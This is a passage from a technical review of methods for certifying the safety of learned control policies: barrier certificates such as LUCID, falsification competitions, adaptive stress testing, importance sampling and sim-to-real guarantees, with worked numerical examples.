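Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *LUCID*, present a tool that needs far less data. They describe it as the first that can give quantified safety guarantees for random systems of unknown form from a finite set of recorded transitions.

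The user supplies transition data, which consists of pairs of a state and the state that followed it under the policy. The user also specifies the starting states, the unsafe set and the number of steps T.

**Conditional mean embedding.** LUCID estimates the average next value of B from the recorded transitions, giving more weight to those that began in similar states:

E[B(s′)] ≈ k(s)ᵀ (K + NλI)⁻¹ B(S′)

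This is the formula for a Gaussian-process prediction, with the same k(s) and K. The values of B at the N recorded next states, B(S′), replace the recorded outcomes, and λ is a small number that limits the influence of noise. The weights do not depend on B, so LUCID can calculate them before it finds a certificate.

**Fourier-series barrier.** LUCID builds B as a constant plus a sum of waves:

B(s) = α₀ + Σ [αᵢ cos(ωᵢ·s) + βᵢ sin(ωᵢ·s)]

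The frequencies ωᵢ are fixed and only the amplitudes α and β are unknown, so all three conditions on B are linear in the unknowns.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, but LUCID checks them only on a regular lattice of points. A sum of waves with a limited highest frequency cannot change much between closely spaced points, so making the conditions slightly stricter at the lattice points covers the gaps. LUCID then solves a linear program to find the amplitudes, η and c that minimise η + cT.

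In the simplest benchmark, a number between −1 and 1 halves at every step and receives a small random push. It starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and values beyond ±0.9 are unsafe. LUCID found a certificate with η = 0.006 and c = 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.93 for 15 steps. Casablanca and colleagues used 1,000 transitions for each of their four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Lattice points | Computing time | Guaranteed safety probability |
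|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 1 | 15 | 300 | 1 second | 0.93 |
| Nonlinear system "Barr2" | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 4 min 38 s | 0.63 |
| Nonlinear system "Barr3" | 2 | 5 | 108,900 | 3 min 20 s | 0.52 |
| Car with a neural-network controller overtaking another | 3 | 5 | 343,000 | 94 min | 0.54 |

In simulations from selected starting states, these systems were safe about 95 to 100 per cent of the time, so most of the bounds are far too low. The table shows the best result for each benchmark from a range of settings, and other settings for the overtaking car gave bounds as low as 0.10. For Barr2, η is 0.18 and c is about 0.04, so the certificate gives no guarantee beyond about 22 steps.

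LUCID is difficult to apply to larger systems because the number of lattice points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 70 points per variable, as for the overtaking car, a system with ten variables would need almost 3 × 10¹⁸ points. Methods that divide the state space into cells, which LUCID does not do, have a similar problem.

### How much of a model remains

LUCID does not need equations, but it probably still relies on a model. Casablanca and colleagues write that its estimator is used to "learn the underlying system dynamics". The estimator predicts averages for states that nobody recorded, and those predictions can be wrong. Gracia and Lahijanian, who used the same kind of embedding, had to assume a bound on its error.

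LUCID allows for this error by requiring the certificate to hold for every probability distribution within a robustness radius of the estimated one. If the radius is large enough to include the real system, the bound holds for that system too. But choosing a large enough radius requires bounding the estimator's error, which is the problem that direct methods were supposed to avoid.

For Barr2 and Barr3, Casablanca and colleagues certified safety only with respect to the distribution estimated from the data. Their bounds of 0.63 and 0.52 therefore come with no stated confidence that they hold for the system that produced the data. Allowing for error in the estimate could weaken them considerably. With the settings for Barr2, a radius of 0.001 would add 0.016 to c and lower the five-step bound from 0.63 to 0.55, and a radius of 0.01 would leave no guarantee.

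The estimator still has an advantage over an ordinary learned model, because it only has to be accurate about B. Casablanca and colleagues also reply that the estimate converges to the true average as the data increase. This is a good reason to collect more data, but engineers cannot use it to determine how large the error is after 1,000 transitions.

The scenario approach comes closer to working without a model. It relies on the Lipschitz constant rather than on predictions at unsampled states. But that constant is also knowledge about the system, and in the room example it came from assumptions about how strongly the next temperature depends on the present one. The difference between certifying with and without a model is smallest for linear systems, because recordings rich enough to certify a linear system also determine its equations.

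### Known physics and unknown disturbances

Wu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the physics is known and only the random disturbances are unknown. This would suit a drone when engineers trust its equations of motion but know the wind only from measurements. Wu and colleagues record disturbances and look for a region that the system would not leave in one step under any of those recorded.

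If the function that defines the region has m adjustable coefficients, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) recorded disturbances are enough to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the system stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ from every starting state in it. For 15 coefficients, ε = 1 per cent and 99.9 per cent confidence, engineers need 4,382 recordings. The lower bound on the probability is then 0.95 for five steps, but only 0.37 for a hundred. The bound also assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, whereas a gust of wind may last for many steps.

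This method can certify more states than a proof against every possible disturbance. In one two-variable system, the strict proof covered 45 per cent of the safe set, while the method based on recordings covered 65 per cent with ε = 1 per cent. In a predator-prey model, the strict proof covered nothing, while the method based on recordings covered 73 per cent with ε = 10 per cent. Both methods failed on a jet engine model.

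Wu and colleagues also tried a probabilistic barrier certificate, using the average over the recorded disturbances plus an allowance for error. It worked for the jet engine, and in their three main examples its bounds were on average only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than with a known distribution. But it covers a single step, and the confidence applies only to one state chosen in advance. A run soon reaches other states, so engineers cannot simply multiply the result over several steps. Wu and colleagues leave the extension to several steps, and systems with unknown physics, to future work. Their largest example had six state variables.

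### Where the data would come from

The more general methods need data that a working grid or reactor cannot safely supply. LUCID assumes that the starting states of the recorded transitions are drawn independently and uniformly from the whole state space, including the unsafe set. In the linear benchmark, a tenth of the range is unsafe, so about 100 of the 1,000 transitions start there. In the room example, about 15 per cent of the sampled temperatures were above the limit. To collect such data on a grid, engineers would have to repeatedly set the voltages at random, sometimes beyond what the equipment can withstand, and record one step each time.

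Operators have enormous records of normal operation, but successive measurements are almost identical, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand independent samples. Casablanca and colleagues cite research on dependent data in reply. If the influence of a system's past states fades quickly enough, engineers can treat a long record as a smaller number of independent samples. This accounts for the repetition but not for states missing from the record. Years of data recorded with ample margins at the relays would not have shown how the Spanish grid behaves when those margins are almost gone.

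LUCID also assumes that the recordings contain the full state. The operators at Three Mile Island could see the water level in the pressurizer, but they had no direct measurement of the level in the reactor. The same pressurizer reading could therefore be followed by safe or dangerous conditions, depending on the unmeasured reactor level. Casablanca and colleagues acknowledge that full measurements are typical of simulated systems, and plan to extend LUCID to partly observed ones. To make it work for larger systems, they suggest simplifying the calculation or building prior knowledge of the dynamics into the similarity function, though the second option would bring back part of a model.

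Samari and colleagues accept that repeatedly restarting a real system is slow, costly and disruptive. They consider the sampling and Lipschitz methods suitable mainly for simulators. They see methods that exploit the system's structure as the alternative, because these often need only one run. During that run, engineers must still vary the actions enough to reveal how the system responds, which on a live grid means deliberately disturbing it. They must also know the system's structure beforehand.

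Direct methods are promising for simulators whose equations engineers cannot read, such as the compiled inverter models that grid planners receive. A direct method could in principle certify a policy on such a model. However, an inverter's abrupt disconnection can make the Lipschitz constant very large or infinite, and LUCID assumes that the dynamics are continuous.

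## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

Engineers can search for failures by running a simulator, even if they cannot read its equations or its behaviour changes abruptly, as when an inverter disconnects. A simulator only has to produce the next state, so it can contain the complete control software of a car or an aircraft. Tools that prove safety can handle only far smaller systems. Corso and colleagues note that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for proofs that analyse their weights. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write that, to their knowledge, nobody can yet establish that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic.

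A simulated crash is also more useful to engineers than a failed proof, which may only mean that the tool overestimated the range of states the system could reach. Engineers can replay the crash from the exact inputs that caused it, find the fault, change the policy and run the same inputs again. But a search that finds no failures may have missed them, so engineers need good ways to search and a way to estimate how often the policy would fail in use.

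### Falsification as optimisation

Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a system violate a requirement. If failures are rare, random inputs may never produce one, and knowing only that every run passed doesn't help choose which inputs to try next. Most falsification tools therefore score each run by its margin, which is how far the system stayed from the unsafe set, and look for inputs that lower the margin until it is negative, which means the system has failed.

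In the earlier example, a car follows another at 30 metres, with both going 20 m/s. If the leader brakes to a stop at b m/s², the safety margin, which is the gap left at the end, is 200/b − 23.3 metres. The margin is 16.7 metres when the leader brakes at 5 m/s², 5.2 metres at 7 and 1.7 metres at 8. The follower passes all three tests, but the margin shrinks as the leader brakes harder, so the search tries 9 m/s² and finds a collision, with a margin of −1.1 metres.

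Realistic searches have many more inputs. In one standard problem, a computer controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars for 100 seconds and can change both every five seconds, so it chooses 40 numbers. If each number had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁴⁰ combinations.

Requirements often concern several quantities over time. If a condition must always hold, the run's margin is the smallest margin at any moment, and if it must hold at least once, the run's margin is the largest. Combining quantities with different units can mislead the search. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 50 for the first eight seconds whenever its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds. A run satisfies this requirement if the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm or the speed stays below 50, so its margin is the larger of the margins for these two conditions. If the engine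 peaks at 3,500 rpm, the margin is 500 at any speed, so the search can't use it to find runs where the car goes faster.

### Learned models that propose failures

Some simulations take hours, so a search that needs a thousand of them is impractical. A learned model can do most of the searching instead. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a tool called ARIsTEO that works as follows:

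1. Run the simulator and fit a fast, approximate model to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search the approximate model for inputs with a negative margin.
3. Run the simulator with those inputs.
4. If the simulator also fails, report the failure. Otherwise, use the new run to improve the approximate model, and search again.

As in Mosaic's search for failures, the learned model's error doesn't need a bound, because the simulator checks every candidate failure. An error can still waste a simulation or cause the search to miss a failure.

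Another tool, FlexiFal, uses a decision tree to predict the margin from a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The answers that lead to a negative prediction define a range of inputs to try in the simulator.

Engineers can use the same approach when the simulator is easy to run and the real system is hard to test. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) points out that failures in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. Its method combines many runs of the easy-to-run system with a few runs of the target system. It learns how large the first system's errors are in different kinds of scenario, corrects for them, and chooses the next scenarios for the target, favouring realistic ones unlike those already tested. In tests on driving, robotic manipulation and the speed control of a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many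 failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

### The 2026 falsification competition

Khandait and colleagues compared eight tools on simulated cars, engines and other systems. Each tool had ten attempts to violate each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts for three of the tools and for random testing, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets.

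| Requirement | Random testing | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Fuel mixture settles within 1 s of a sudden throttle change | 0 | No result | 10 (2.5) | 10 (1.3) |

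CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose inputs step by step, rewarding those that bring the run closer to a violation. Its attempts were limited to 100 simulations. ForeSee is designed to avoid comparing quantities with different units, such as speed and engine revolutions.

GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, to suggest inputs. The model receives the requirement, the names of the inputs and the margins of earlier runs. In all ten attempts, its first suggestion made the car exceed the speed limit, whereas random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations. Anyone who knows what a throttle does could have guessed that pressing it fully and staying off the brake would work. The requirement that combines engine revolutions and speed has no such obvious answer, and GPT-5 needed hundreds of simulations to violate it.

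Random testing found a violation in all ten attempts for about half of the requirements, so these were easy to violate. The learned model in ARIsTEO helped with some problems and hurt with others. ARIsTEO found a violation of the fuel-mixture requirement after an average of six simulations, but it found a violation of the combined requirement in only four of ten attempts, while random testing found one in all ten. Khandait and colleagues chose not to name a best tool.

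In one problem, a neural network controls a steam condenser's energy balance and cooling water, and the pressure must stay within a narrow range. No tool found an input that violated this requirement. A method called Part-X estimated, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.0027 per cent of inputs do. This is weak evidence of safety, because Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for a requirement about gear changes, even though it had found violations of that requirement in all ten attempts. Random testing found a violation of the gear requirement after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs violate it.

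### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure can return one that hardly matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No policy could avoid that crash, so engineers learn nothing about their own policy from it. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. It requires a disturbance model, which gives the probability of everything the environment might do, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's step.

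If the disturbances in a run are independent, the probability of the run is the product of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning methods because they maximise a sum of rewards. Here the learner chooses the disturbances and tries to make the policy fail. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the policy failed, or otherwise a penalty that grows with how far the system stayed from failure.

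For example, suppose the errors of a distance sensor follow a bell curve. One reading that is off by five standard deviations would cause a crash, and so would four readings in a row that are each off by two. The logarithm of the bell curve falls by half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations, so the single large error lowers it by 5²/2 = 12.5 and the four smaller ones lower it by a total of 4 × 2²/2 = 8. The four smaller errors are therefore about e⁴·⁵ ≈ 90 times as likely, and engineers should deal with them first.

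The method can work with a simulator whose state is hidden. Lee and colleagues need to control only its random number generator. The same starting number, or seed, always produces the same random events, so the search can choose a seed at each step and return to any earlier point by repeating the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also treats the simulator as a black box, which has to output only how likely the chosen disturbances were and whether a failure occurred.

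Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. They searched for the most likely near-collisions involving two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside the system it was to replace and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Engineers could use this type of comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

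Lee and colleagues searched for failures by building a tree of possible disturbances and exploring its most promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a neural network to choose the disturbances instead, and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less computation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for maritime systems.

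Knowing the most likely failure is not enough to estimate how often the policy fails overall. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, but there are a million different failures of about that probability, the policy fails about once in a thousand runs.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

To estimate the overall failure rate, engineers have to draw runs at random from the conditions of use, as in the earlier example of 3,000 runs without a failure. If the policy fails with probability p, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability

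(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n runs without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, traffic on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles.

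Measuring the death rate would take longer still. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. All these figures assume the policy stays the same, so a company that changes its software every month cannot simply add up the miles driven with different versions.

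For aircraft, He and colleagues cite an even stricter threshold of one failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets this threshold would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Very rare failures are difficult to measure even in simulation, where runs are cheaper and harm nobody. If a policy fails with a small probability p in each run, n runs will produce about np failures, with a typical random error of √(np). The relative error is therefore 1/√(np). A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, which takes 10⁸ runs if the policy fails once in a million. The estimate will still be off by more than 10 per cent about one time in three. Reducing this to one time in twenty takes 3.8 × 10⁸ runs.

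If each run takes a second, 10⁸ runs take about three years on one processor but 28 hours on a thousand. Estimating the probability of a failure that occurs once in a billion runs would take about three years even on a thousand processors.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimate of the failure rate is

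(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. If the simulation makes a scenario a thousand times as common as it is in traffic, each failure in it counts for a thousandth.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1 per cent of those runs and in no others. The true failure rate is then one in a million. Engineers make the car ahead brake hard in half of the simulated runs, so each hard-braking run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, they can expect 10,000 cases of hard braking and 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10 per cent. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs to achieve the same error.

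For traffic, both p and q usually come from a learned model. A model fitted to recordings of ordinary driving supplies the natural probabilities that drivers brake, change lanes or cut in under given circumstances. At each moment in the simulation, a program estimates which manoeuvres by other vehicles could lead to a crash with the tested car and makes those more likely. The weight of the run is the product of the ratios from all its steps. If the program altered the probabilities at every step of a long run, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate, so altering them only at critical moments is better.

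In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and five co-authors reported in *Nature* that testing in an environment of this kind was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic. They trained the other vehicles by reinforcement learning on only the critical moments, and tested a real car on a track in simulated traffic.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent testers assess self-driving cars before companies deploy them on a large scale. The testers would estimate a car's crash rate by importance sampling, and separately put it through predefined situations, as in a human driving test. They would not need to know how the car's software works.

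The separate driving test matters because importance sampling is unreliable when a policy fails in situations the engineers did not expect. In the example above, a run without hard braking has a weight of about 2. If one such run crashed, it would add 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, a hundred times the original result. If none crashed in 20,000 runs, the engineers would learn little about how often the policy fails in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A simulation that concentrates on aggressive drivers could miss many such failures.

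### Hazards missing from the traffic model

The estimate also depends on p, and extra runs cannot correct an error in p. Suppose the traffic model gives hard braking a probability of one in 10 million instead of one in 10,000. The simulation still produces the same 100 crashes, but each counts for a thousandth as much, and the estimated failure rate is one in a billion. If the model gives hard braking a probability of zero, the crashes have no weight. Falsification is less vulnerable to this error because it does not weight failures by their probability. It can find the crash as long as the permitted inputs include hard braking.

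Learned traffic models can be badly wrong about rare events because they are trained on recordings of mostly uneventful driving. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained neural networks to predict a vehicle's acceleration and the standard deviation of that prediction. Real accelerations differed from the prediction by more than five standard deviations about 71,000 times as often, on average, as they would under the bell curve that many traffic models assume. Simulators that rely on this assumption therefore often fail to produce realistic crash rates.

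Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with one that falls more slowly. In their formula, the probability of a deviation larger than σ is

δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from fitting the curve to data. For Waymo's self-driving cars, a is 4.1 and k is −0.23, so about 3 per cent of deviations exceed five standard deviations. The bell curve gives less than one in a million. No distribution can have more than 4 per cent of its values that far out if the standard deviation is correct, so part of the problem is probably that the networks predicted standard deviations that were too small. With the new curve, simulated crash rates agreed with real statistics.

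This is good evidence that the choice of curve strongly affects how many crashes a simulation contains. However, a better curve for acceleration only corrects the probability of behaviour that the model already includes. A traffic model that contains only vehicles gives no probability to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. Crash records can help fill such gaps, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses them to steer a learned traffic model towards realistic hazards. But crash records are sparse and cover some types of crash much better than others.

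He and colleagues warn that simulation can severely underestimate risk for this reason, and because the simulated vehicle may differ from the real one. They still prefer a limit on the failure rate to a proof of absolute safety, because they consider such a proof impractical for systems that must operate in many environments. But they want a proof, accounting for the simulator's errors, that the real failure rate is below the limit.

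### Statistical checks during training

Most of these methods test a finished policy. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, make testing part of the training:

1. Train a neural-network policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
2. Test the policy on new random scenarios.
3. If it fails in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and train again.
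4. If it passes enough in a row, stop and issue a certificate.

The training method makes many small random changes to the network's parameters, simulates the results, and moves the parameters in the direction that worked best. A policy has to avoid all unsafe states and earn a minimum reward. The certificate gives 99 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

For a single policy, 459 passes in a row would be enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 1 per cent. But SMC-ES may test many policies before one passes, and each is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 passes. A policy that fails in more than 1 per cent of scenarios has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the risk of certifying a bad policy would be below half a per cent even after testing a hundred policies.

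The experiments used simulated robots that learn to walk or run. Of 25 ready-made policies from a public collection, only 6 passed the safety test. SMC-ES produced certified policies for all the robots, including a humanoid. Its guaranteed minimum reward for the humanoid was 12,240, higher than the published average rewards of the ten methods it was compared with. For a four-legged robot, its guaranteed minimum was 6,505, while the best of the other methods averaged 10,133. With small random errors in the sensors and motors, the humanoid's guaranteed minimum fell to 10,978.

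Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or nearly 11,000 processor-hours in total. The other methods needed about 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls, but the certificate allows it to fail in up to one scenario in a hundred, far too often for a car. To certify a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, a policy would have to pass 4.6 million simulations in a row, and every failure would send it back to training. The certificate also applies only to the simulator, and Curcio and colleagues have not yet tried the policies on physical robots.

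## Whether a result on a learned model holds for the real system

A safety result for a learned model can be mathematically correct but false for the real system if that system breaks one of the result's assumptions. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, call this the fundamental limitation of any safety analysis that uses a model, whether learned or derived. They add that engineers who allow for large model errors can guarantee safety only in a small region, which limits what the policy can do, but if they allow for too little error, the guarantee may not apply to the real system.

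Learned models have further weaknesses because they depend on which data engineers recorded, under which policy and when.

### Errors that grow over a run

A model that predicts one step well can be badly wrong after fifty. Let ε be the largest error in a single prediction, and let L be the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. If the prediction is already off by e, the next one is off by at most Le + ε. Starting from no error, the error after T steps is therefore at most

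ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this is 0.57 after 20 steps and 11.6 after 50. To reduce the 50-step figure to 0.57, engineers would have to make each one-step prediction about 20 times as accurate.

This is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. The policy also affects L. A policy that steers a car back to the middle of its lane makes differences shrink, and with L = 0.9 the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the run lasts. During the Spanish blackout, differences grew instead, as each disconnection led to more.

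Growing errors are mainly a problem for claims based only on one-step accuracy. Reachable sets already carry the error forward from step to step, and ReCORS measures it over whole runs. Accounting for the error in these ways may make the bands too wide to prove anything.

The one-step bound ε may also fail in states far from the data, so engineers can define a region where they trust the model. For example, if the model is off by at most 0.01 in recorded states, and its error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then it is off by at most 0.06 within 0.1 of a recorded state. Engineers can verify the policy with 0.06 as the error bound if they also prove that the system stays in the region. But a car kept in such a region could not make an emergency stop unless the data included some. The 0.5 is also assumed or estimated, and may be too low. A model that computes its own uncertainty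 does not remove this problem. Schoellig and colleagues point out that one common type becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong form for the equations.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the error bound vary with the state and the action, so the policy needs wide margins only where the model is poor. An earlier controller for a small wheeled robot used a bound of this kind that ignored randomness. In a detailed simulator with random effects, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position. The new method averages over many random outcomes at each sampled state. Its proof bounds the error of each average separately but not all the errors together, which is the same gap that Wu and colleagues found in the proof for the heated room.

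### New policies and old data

A conformal error band may not hold for a policy other than the one that produced the calibration runs. If those runs come from a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the model may predict them to within centimetres. A policy that follows the car ahead more closely will sometimes brake at 6 m/s², and the calibration errors can't be used to estimate how wrong the model is during such hard braking. Training a policy on the learned model can add to the problem, because optimisation tends to find the states where the model overstates how well the policy performs.

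Recalibrating with runs under the new policy requires running that policy on the real system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

Engineers can also ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution close to the old one, as LUCID does with its robustness radius. One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is at most 0.03, a band that misses 5 per cent of the old runs misses at most 8 per cent of the new ones. To keep the miss rate at 5 per cent, engineers must calibrate for 2 per cent, which widens the band. If the distance may be 0.05 or more, no finite band is sure to be wide enough. Even a small change in the policy can produce a larger distance than this. If the new policy deviates from the old one with a probability of 1 per cent at every step, the distance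 between the distributions of whole runs can reach 0.18 after 20 steps.

*SPiDR* (2025) builds this kind of robustness into training. It trains the policy in simulators with different parameters and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever their predictions of the next state differ. Under assumptions about how far the simulators can differ from reality, the resulting policy provably stays within its safety cost limit in the real environment. The policy may avoid regions that are safe but uncertain in simulation. In experiments on real robots, this caution did little harm to performance, and the method performed at least as well as ordinary training with varied simulators.

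Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present a way to assess a new policy before anyone runs it. Their method, Dejavu, needs an old policy that already operates safely and chooses its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities and those of the physics. When engineers divide the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, the physics cancels, and they need no model to calculate the result:

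weight = [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)]

Dejavu multiplies each safety cost in the old policy's records by this weight, much as in importance sampling. It then averages the weighted costs to estimate the new policy's average cost.

Dejavu uses an imaginary series of bets to decide when the estimate is good enough. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that the new policy's average cost is below the limit. If it is actually above the limit, the gambler cannot expect to win and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Engineers can therefore deploy the policy as soon as the gambler has 20 units, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error. For an endless series of updates, they divide a fixed total risk among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test gets half of it, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth.

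A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but engineers who train policies in one will need more real data and see more candidates fail. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess used simulators for both the training and target environments. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic and allowed a total risk of 10 per cent. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than *SPiDR*. An older test of the same kind was also safe but hardly improved its policy.

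The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a run's weight is 6.7 after 20 steps and 117 after 50, so a few runs dominate the estimate. The new policy therefore has to stay close to the old one. Dejavu also limits an average cost, and Ma and colleagues consider such a limit too weak for safety. If engineers counted a failed run as 1 and any other run as 0, the average would be the failure probability. But to certify a rate below one in a million, they would need at least 3 million runs, even if the two policies were identical.

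### Causes missing from the recordings

A learned model can also be wrong because an unrecorded factor influenced the recorded actions. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives an example with a hidden condition that is present half of the time. One action is always safe when the condition is absent, but safe only 10 per cent of the time when it is present. Whoever produced the data could see the condition and never took the action when it was present, so the action is safe every time in the recordings. A policy that takes the action without seeing the condition stays safe with a probability of only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. More recordings of the same kind would make engineers more confident that the action is always safe.

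Data from human drivers and operators are especially likely to have this problem, because people react to things that no sensor records. It does not arise if a computer chose the actions and engineers recorded everything it used to choose them, as in Dejavu.

Jing and Nakahira designed a safety certificate for systems with hidden conditions. It requires an estimate of Q for every observed state and action. Q is the probability that the system stays safe until the end of the run if the controller takes that action now and follows a reference policy afterwards. At each step, the controller may take only actions whose Q is at least the average Q over the reference policy's actions. The expected safety probability then never falls, so if it starts above 80 per cent, it stays above 80 per cent.

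To estimate Q from misleading recordings, engineers can use a method from causal statistics called front-door adjustment. It requires a recorded variable m through which the action has its entire effect. In a given observed state, the probability of the next state after action a is

Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(next state | a′, m) P(a′)

Every term comes from the recordings. The inner sum averages over all recorded actions a′, weighted by how often each occurs, which removes the link between the action and the hidden condition. For a driver on a slippery road, a could be the pedal position and m the brake pressure. The method works only if the hidden condition does not affect m directly, so it would fail with anti-lock brakes, which release pressure when the wheels slip.

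Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps. The drivers in the recordings could see how slippery the road was and braked harder when it was slippery, but the recordings did not include road conditions. With the certificate, the car met its target of 80 per cent safety, while an existing method that relied on the recorded probabilities missed it. However, Jing and Nakahira supplied the certificate with an unbiased estimate of Q, so the test skipped the hardest step. They also assume that, given the observed state, the hidden condition does not depend on the past, whereas a real road that was icy a moment ago is probably still icy.

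Engineers could avoid the bias by having a computer choose actions at random while it records data, but that may be too dangerous on a public road or a live grid.

### Changes after the data were recorded

A model that was accurate when engineers fitted it can go out of date, for example when a large data centre connects to the grid or a boiler switches to a different type of coal. The usual remedy is to keep collecting data, but data about a change arrive only after it has happened.

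Suppose engineers always calibrate on the latest 199 runs and set the band's width to the 190th smallest error. The environment then changes so that every new error is larger than all the old ones. The 190th smallest error is still an old one until the set contains ten new runs, so the band is too narrow ten times in a row. If they used only the latest 19 runs and took the largest error, the band would adapt after one miss, but a single run with an unusually large error would also make it very wide.

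*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) derives a limit on the harm from an outdated or inaccurate picture of the environment. The method estimates from N real observations which environment the system is in, and adapts the policy to it. If the policy kept its safety cost below d in every training environment, its expected cost in the real one is at most

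d + L_c ε(N)

where ε(N) is the average estimation error and L_c measures how strongly the cost depends on the environment. The excess over d shrinks as the estimate improves. This assumes that the real environment lies within the range covered in training, and the excess is largest just after a change, when few new observations exist.

### Checking the model during operation

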